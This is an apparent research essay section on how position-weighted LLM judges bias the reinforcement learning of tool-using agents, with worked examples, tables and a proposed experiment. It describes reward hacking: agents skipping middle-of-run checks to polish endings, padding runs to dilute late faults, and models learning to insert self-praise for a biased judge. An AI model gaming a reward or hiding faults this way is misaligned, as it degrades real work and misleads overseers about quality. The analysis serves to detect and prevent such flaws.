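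Uneven weights do not always change which agent scores best. If every weight is positive and improving one step never makes another worse, the highest-scoring agent does every step as well as possible, whatever the weights are. Uneven weights do harm when the agent has to choose between steps, when training ends before the agent has learned everything, or when the agent can alter the weights by making the run longer. The examples below use the invented weights from the discussion of sensible weightings, which are 1.5 in the first fifth of a run, 0.5 in the middle three fifths and 2.0 in the last fifth. They assume that faults do equal harm everywhere, so the correct weight is always 1.

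### Trading the middle for the end

Suppose that an agent close to its output limit can either run a check at step 5 or write a fuller closing message at step 10. Skipping the check lowers the quality of step 5 by 1, and the effort it saves raises the quality of step 10 by 0.4. The run gets worse by 0.6. The judge's score changes by

0.5 × (−1) + 2.0 × 0.4 = +0.3,

so training makes skipping the check more likely.

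The table gives the smallest gain that offsets a fault of size 1 under this judge. The correct figure is 1 in every cell.

| Fault of size 1 in | Gain needed in the opening | Gain needed in the middle | Gain needed in the ending |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Opening | 1 | 3 | 0.75 |
| Middle | 0.33 | 1 | 0.25 |
| Ending | 1.33 | 4 | 1 |

Accepting a fault in the middle in exchange for an ending gain between 0.25 and 1 increases the agent's reward, although it makes the run worse. The table also shows the reverse case, where an agent would repair a fault in its ending whenever doing so lost less than 4 in the middle. It would therefore sacrifice too much for its ending even when the ending really was faulty.

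How often agents face such choices is an empirical question. A tight limit on tokens or steps creates them, and any penalty for length does too.

### Learning slowly from the middle

Even without a trade-off, the agent learns more slowly from middle steps. Take N runs, half with the check and half without, and let σ be the spread of the scores for all other reasons. The difference between the two averages has a standard error of 2σ/√N. For the check to show up at twice the standard error, training needs

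N = 16σ²/w².

With σ = 1, detecting the signal takes 4 runs for a final step, 16 for any step under a flat judge and 64 for a middle step. A middle step takes 16 times as many runs as a final step because its signal is a quarter as strong.

The assumption of equal noise makes the judge look slightly better than it should. If all the noise came from the other nine steps, varying independently by the same amount, the weights would apply to that noise too. A middle step would then need 22 times as many runs as a final step, and about 6 times as many as under a flat judge. An agent whose training stopped at a fixed budget would learn its opening and final steps well and its middle steps less reliably.

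Methods that adapt to noise could widen the gap. *AdaStep* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) estimates a separate credit for each step of an agent's run and relies on that estimate less when most of the variation in scores comes from what happens later. This improved agents in three simulated environments. With a position-weighted judge, however, a useful check in the middle of a run would look much like a step that makes no difference, and the method would shrink the check's credit further.

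### Hiding a fault by running longer

The profile weights each step by how far through the run it falls, so the agent can change the weight of an earlier step by continuing the run.

| Length of the run | Cost of a fault at step 3 | Cost of a fault at step 10 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 steps | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| 15 steps | 1.5 | 0.5 |

Adding five harmless steps moves a fault at step 10 out of the last fifth of the trajectory and reduces the penalty by 1.5 points. Three would be enough to move it. Any judge that averages over steps dilutes faults somewhat, since one fault lowers the average by 0.1 over ten steps and by 0.067 over fifteen. Under the position-weighted judge, the deduction for the same fault falls sixfold, from 0.2 to 0.033.

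Padding a trajectory does not always raise its reward. A fault at step 3 of 10 is in the middle, but at step 3 of 15 it is in the opening and loses three times as many points. So the same harmless steps add 1.5 points after one history, subtract 1 point after another, and change nothing after a clean run. The cancellation in the gradient formula also fails, because later actions cannot change q₁₀ but can change w₁₀, and training credits them for that change. The agent would learn to keep going after a late mistake, perhaps by reopening the order page and reviewing what it had bought.

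A reward is non-Markovian when it depends on the past in this way and not only on the current situation and action. *Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning* (Early, Bewley et al., 2022) discusses learning such rewards from human ratings of whole episodes. One of its examples is a holiday-planning agent that learns from customers' star ratings, which may follow the peak-end rule.

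GRPO can add to the incentive. Its standard form divides each response's loss by its length, so a long bad response gets a smaller penalty per token than a short bad one, as *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) explains. Some later variants drop this division. A judge that marks long runs as failures more often, as in the web-agent analysis that Ameur and colleagues quote, would have the opposite effect, and which effect is stronger would depend on the judge.

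### What a peak-end judge would teach

Let each fault have a size between 0 and 1. A judge that averages the worst step and the last step then takes off half the largest fault plus half the fault at the last step. After a fault of size s, another fault of size r before the last step costs

½ × max(0, r − s),

which is nothing unless the new fault is worse than the old one.

| Faults in a ten-step run | Sum of the faults | Taken off by the peak-end judge |
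| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.6 at step 3 | 0.6 | 0.30 |
| 0.6 at step 3, then 0.5 at each of steps 4 to 9 | 3.6 | 0.30 |
| 0.5 at step 10 only | 0.5 | 0.50 |

The run with seven faults gets the same grade as the run with one, and a better grade than a run with one smaller fault at the end. An agent trained this way would have no reason to be careful between its first bad mistake and its last step. It would also have to fix its worst habit before the score gave any information about the next worst. And an agent that ended a run on a fault could recover half the lost score by adding one harmless step.

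A developer who wants to grade runs by their worst violation intends the reward to ignore milder faults, but not to put extra weight on the last step.

Shi and DiFranzo treat the peak-end pattern as a goal. Their scheduler, APEMO, reallocates computation while the agent works and does not train the model. It computes a "frustration" score from signs such as repetitive output and drift away from the context. When the score suggests a low point, APEMO uses extra computation to repair that turn, and it does the same for the ending. It takes this computation from turns it treats as less important and keeps the total within a cap.

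The researchers tested APEMO on open models with one to two billion parameters. In 20 runs of eight turns, its quality score was 0.079 higher than a peak-end baseline's (95% interval 0.053 to 0.106), a gain of about 14% for 6% more cost. With only two turns, the gain was about 8%. When the researchers deliberately degraded a turn partway through, runs with APEMO finished better by 0.124 (0.052 to 0.192), but the evidence that they recovered faster right after the bad turn was mixed.

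These results show that effort can be shifted towards low points and endings with little extra computation. They are weaker evidence that the runs improved as a whole, because the quality score is a peak-end score. That score could rise while the turns that lost computation got worse, which is the same trade-off as skipping the check at step 5. No people rated the runs, so it is unknown whether users preferred them. The repairs may still be worthwhile, since fixing a low point in the middle of a run can prevent later errors.

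### What comparing runs cancels and what it leaves

GRPO scores each run relative to its group, so anything all the runs share cancels out. *Correct Is Not Enough* (2026) proves the simplest case, that a judge score that is the same for every answer in a group adds nothing to their ranking. If all four runs end with the same closing message, it doesn't matter how heavily the judge weights endings.

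GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which can strengthen a weak signal. Suppose that four runs differ only in whether they did the check at step 5, and the judge scores them 10, 10, 9.5 and 9.5. Their advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1, the same as if the fault had come at the end and the scores had been 10, 10, 8 and 8. The division also amplifies noise in the judge's scores, and *A First-Principles Derivation* lists this amplification of low-variance groups among GRPO's distortions. A judge that answers in whole numbers may also give all four runs a 10, which leaves no learning signal. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026), which compares judge protocols in training, counts groups with identical rewards for this reason.

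Position weights still affect the comparison between runs whenever the runs have faults in different places. For example, two runs might do the check and end plainly, while two others skip the check and polish the ending.

| Runs | True quality | Judge's score | Advantage from true quality | Advantage from the judge |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two with the check | 0 | 0 | +1 | −1 |
| Two with the polished ending | −0.6 | +0.3 | −1 | +1 |

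The scores are relative to the runs with the check. GRPO reverses every advantage at full strength. A scoring error of 0.01 that put the runs in the wrong order would have had the same effect, because dividing by the standard deviation of the group's scores removes the size of the gap. Without that division, the push towards polishing would be proportional to the judge's small preference.

Larger groups do not correct the bias from a position-weighted reward. *SocialRL*, a 2026 paper on training models for social conversations, derives that GRPO approaches the ordinary policy gradient, up to a positive scale, as the group grows, with an error proportional to one over the group size. But this is the gradient of the reward GRPO receives, so with a position-weighted judge, a larger group makes training follow the wrong objective more closely.

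The ending has the most influence when the runs are otherwise equal. *EFRame* (2025) describes this for rewards that combine accuracy with extras such as length. When all the answers in a group are right, or all are wrong, the extras determine the advantages, and training may reward a wrong answer for being short. Similarly, if every run in a group makes the same mistake in the middle, a well-written closing message would determine the advantages. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) multiplies the task reward by its length signal instead of adding them, so length has little effect when the task goes badly. The same could work for endings, provided that task success is judged by something other than the closing message.

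Some developers have the judge compare the runs directly. OpenPipe's *RULER*, a reward function for training agents, puts several runs of one task into a single prompt, preferably four to eight, and asks for a score between 0 and 1 for each. GRPO uses the gaps between scores as well as their order, although RULER's documentation justifies this method by saying that only the relative rankings matter. Scores of 1, 0.9 and 0 give the middle run a positive advantage, while 1, 0.1 and 0 give it a negative one. A position-weighted judge can therefore distort training even when it ranks every run correctly.

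Comparing runs also changes what GRPO optimises. When a run's reward depends only on that run, subtracting the group average reduces noise without changing the expected update. Gao, Shi and colleagues (2026) prove in *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* that this no longer holds when the reward depends on the other runs. If each run's reward is the share of its groupmates that it beats, the group's average reward is always one half, however good the agent becomes. GRPO still trains the agent to produce runs that beat the others, and in a group of eight it gives this objective 8/7 of its usual weight.

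A position-weighted judge tends to prefer the run with the better ending. *A Unified Training Lifecycle for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Lyngkhoi, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) presents AgentTune, a library whose ranking mode does not allow ties. If two runs had equally harmful faults, one at step 5 and the other at step 10, the judge would have to prefer one, and under the example profile it would always prefer the run with the fault at step 5. AgentTune also picks the judge's prompt at random for each call, so that an agent can't adapt to one fixed wording. Since wording can shift which steps a judge blames, this might average out some position effects, but only if the prompts bias the judge towards different steps.

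### Spreading one score over the steps

A different response to a single late score is to divide it among the steps. *RUDDER* (2018) is the best-known method. As *Visual Causal-chain Bookmarking* (2026) explains, it trains a second model to predict the final score from each partial run, then rewards each step with the change in the prediction:

reward at step t = predicted score after step t − predicted score after step t − 1.

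The changes add up to the predicted final score. In a test task with a reward delayed by 20 steps, *RUDDER* needed about 1,050 episodes on average, while the best competing method needed about 35,900.

This would help an agent learn from the middle of a run, because a skipped check would lower the prediction immediately, before later steps could obscure its effect. But it would not correct the position weights. The prediction model learns to forecast the judge's score, so it also takes off 0.5 for a fault in the middle and 2.0 for one at the end. If a fault occurs at step 10 and the forecast doesn't account for further steps, padding would earn a reward, because the forecast would rise as the fault moved away from the end.

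Other methods assume that an episode's score is the plain sum of its step rewards. *Reinforcement Learning with Trajectory Feedback* (Efroni, Merlis and Mannor, 2020) recovers those rewards by least squares, which chooses the values that best reproduce the scores. Suppose a judge with the example profile supplied the scores, and the fit gave each kind of action the same value at every position. An action that always came in the middle would get half its true value. One that came half the time in the middle and half in the last fifth would get 1.25 times its true value. If the fit allowed a separate value at each position, it would reproduce the judge's profile exactly and pass it on to the agent.

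*Episodic Return Decomposition by Difference of Implicitly Assigned Sub-Trajectory Reward* (2023) describes two methods related to this approach. One divides the score equally among all steps. The other fits the step rewards from random subsets of each run, as a compromise between equal division and the full fit. None of these methods can detect a position effect from the scores alone, because a fault of size 1 with a weight of 0.5 lowers the score as much as a fault of size 0.5 with a weight of 1.

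There is also theory for scores that are not sums. *On the Theory of Reinforcement Learning with Once-per-Episode Feedback* (Chatterji, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2021) gives an efficient algorithm that learns from one good-or-bad label per episode. *Reinforcement Learning from Multi-level and Episodic Human Feedback* (2025) extends this to labels with several grades, which are closer to a judge's 0-to-10 scale. Both papers measure success by how closely the agent matches the best policy according to the labels, so a labeller's preference for endings carries over to that policy.

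This bias is a known concern in learning from human preferences. *Interpretable Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Tree-Structured Reward Functions* (2021) warns that people who watch a run unfold may overweight its late and intense moments. Its experiments used short, side-by-side videos of two runs to reduce the effect.

### Reward from the judge's own gradients

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Grad2Reward*, divide the score according to the judge's internal workings. The judge reads a response and answers whether it meets a criterion. One backward pass through the judge, the computation that training normally uses to adjust weights, then shows how sensitive the verdict is to each token of the response. Multiplying this sensitivity by the token's embedding (its numerical representation) gives an attribution score bₜ. The method turns these into shares and divides the reward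 r accordingly:

αₜ = e^(bₜ/τ) / (e^(b₁/τ) + … + e^(bₙ/τ)), and rₜ = αₜ × r,

where τ sets how concentrated the shares are. A token's return is its own reward plus the rewards of all later tokens, and GRPO then compares returns across all the tokens in the group.

Grad2Reward worked on single answers to medical and scientific questions. With a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, the score on a health benchmark rose from 32.2 before training to 39.5 with ordinary GRPO and 44.5 with Grad2Reward. In two training runs on medical questions, Grad2Reward needed 1.7 to 1.9 times fewer steps to match ordinary GRPO. But the way the shares are computed matters, since versions that used only the size of the gradient scored higher than ordinary GRPO on two of the four datasets and lower on the other two.

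Zhang and colleagues name long agent tasks as a next step. With a position-weighted judge, the gradients would accurately identify the steps that produced the verdict, but those would be the wrong steps to base it on. To illustrate, we can treat each step of a ten-step run as one token and assume that the shares follow the example profile.

| Step | Share of the reward | Return (this step and later ones) |
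| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.15 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 0.05 | 0.60 |
| 10 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

If the agent skips the check at step 5 and the judge still marks the criterion as met, step 5 gets a positive share, because the formula never produces a negative one. It also collects the shares of every later step, including the heavily weighted ending. If the judge marks the criterion as failed, no step gets anything, so an ordinary criterion does not locate the fault. A rubric can also include criteria that describe faults and carry negative weights, and those would locate it.

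The formula would also reward the agent for making the verdict depend more on the current and later steps, whether or not the run improved. Suppose a more striking closing message raises the share of step 10 from 0.20 to 0.40 while the verdict stays the same. The other shares shrink in proportion, and the return of step 5 rises from 0.60 to 0.70.

In *From Reasoning to Agentic*, Zhang (2026) surveys 69 papers on credit assignment in language models and treats credit from judges as a proxy until someone checks it against an intervention, such as restoring the state before an action and trying another one. Shen and colleagues' restarts of a coding agent are a check of this kind, and could show whether the share a gradient method assigns to each step matches the harm that step did.

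### Would an agent pick up the bias?

A model trained with a flawed judge does not always pick up the judge's flaws. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, Yue and Vance (2026) ran 814 training runs in which small models learned to answer short questions or say "I don't know". One grader accepted wrong answers in an arbitrary pattern unrelated to the subject. The trained models exploited this on the training questions, where the grader accepted 83–85% of their wrong answers. On new questions it accepted only 35–36%, the rate expected by chance.

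Errors about a recognisable kind of question did carry over to new questions. The 750 training questions included twelve about the capitals of former states that Llama-3.1-8B had answered correctly. When the researchers rejected all twelve answers by hand and changed nothing else, the model refused to answer 90% of new questions about former-state capitals it knew, compared with 5% when they accepted all twelve. It also refused most of the capital questions on which the judge would have accepted its answer. Accuracy and the overall refusal rate did not reveal this loss.

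An agent can easily recognise its position in a run, since it can see how many steps it has taken and usually decides when to stop. If the result carries over, a judge that slightly neglects middle steps could teach an agent to skip checks there as a general habit, and average task scores might not show it. Going from short questions to agent runs is a large extrapolation, though, because refusing is a single easy action that works for any question, whereas neglecting the middle of a run takes many forms.

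The best template for a direct test is CHERRL, an environment that Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. It adds one known bias to a judge's score and keeps everything else the same. The score rises by 0.5 whenever the response contains a chosen feature, which can be particular words, a blessing, self-praise or a certain format. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on two datasets of single responses, with each bias in turn.

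In six of the eight combinations, the model learned to produce the feature, and the biased score kept rising while the clean score stalled or fell. This began between training steps 68 and 478. On a health benchmark, the model scored 42.8 before training, 47.4 after training with the clean judge and 36.1 after training with the bonus for self-praise. The model tended to discover a bias sooner when the feature was already correlated with good answers early in training. Agents that finish a task usually also write a confident closing message, so they might discover a bias towards endings relatively early.

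No published training run appears to vary only a judge's position weights, so the predictions in this section are untested. A clean test would start without a language-model judge. In a simulated workplace task with ten or more independent steps, all equally important, a program could score every step and combine the scores under four sets of weights:

- equal weights
- the example profile, with a heavy opening and ending
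- the reverse, with a heavy middle
- the same weights as the example profile, assigned to positions at random for each task

The random weights control for the noise that uneven weights add. They average 1 at every position, so any difference between agents trained with them and agents trained with the example profile must come from position itself. All the agents would start from the same model and train on the same tasks, with several random seeds to average out variation between runs. The comparison would use the unweighted quality of each step on new tasks.

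According to the derivation, agents trained on the example profile under a tight output limit should do worse in the middle and better at the end than agents trained on equal weights. With a generous limit, a fixed number of steps and long training, the gap should close, because the agent no longer has to choose between steps. A remaining gap would suggest that the agent had learned a broader habit of carelessness, as Yue and Vance's models did with capitals. If the agent could choose how many steps to take, it should add steps after late faults but not after early ones.

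A real judge could then replace the program, once a fault-moving experiment had measured how the judge weights each position. Researchers would need to repeat that measurement during training, because the judge's weighting may change as the agent changes the length and style of its runs.
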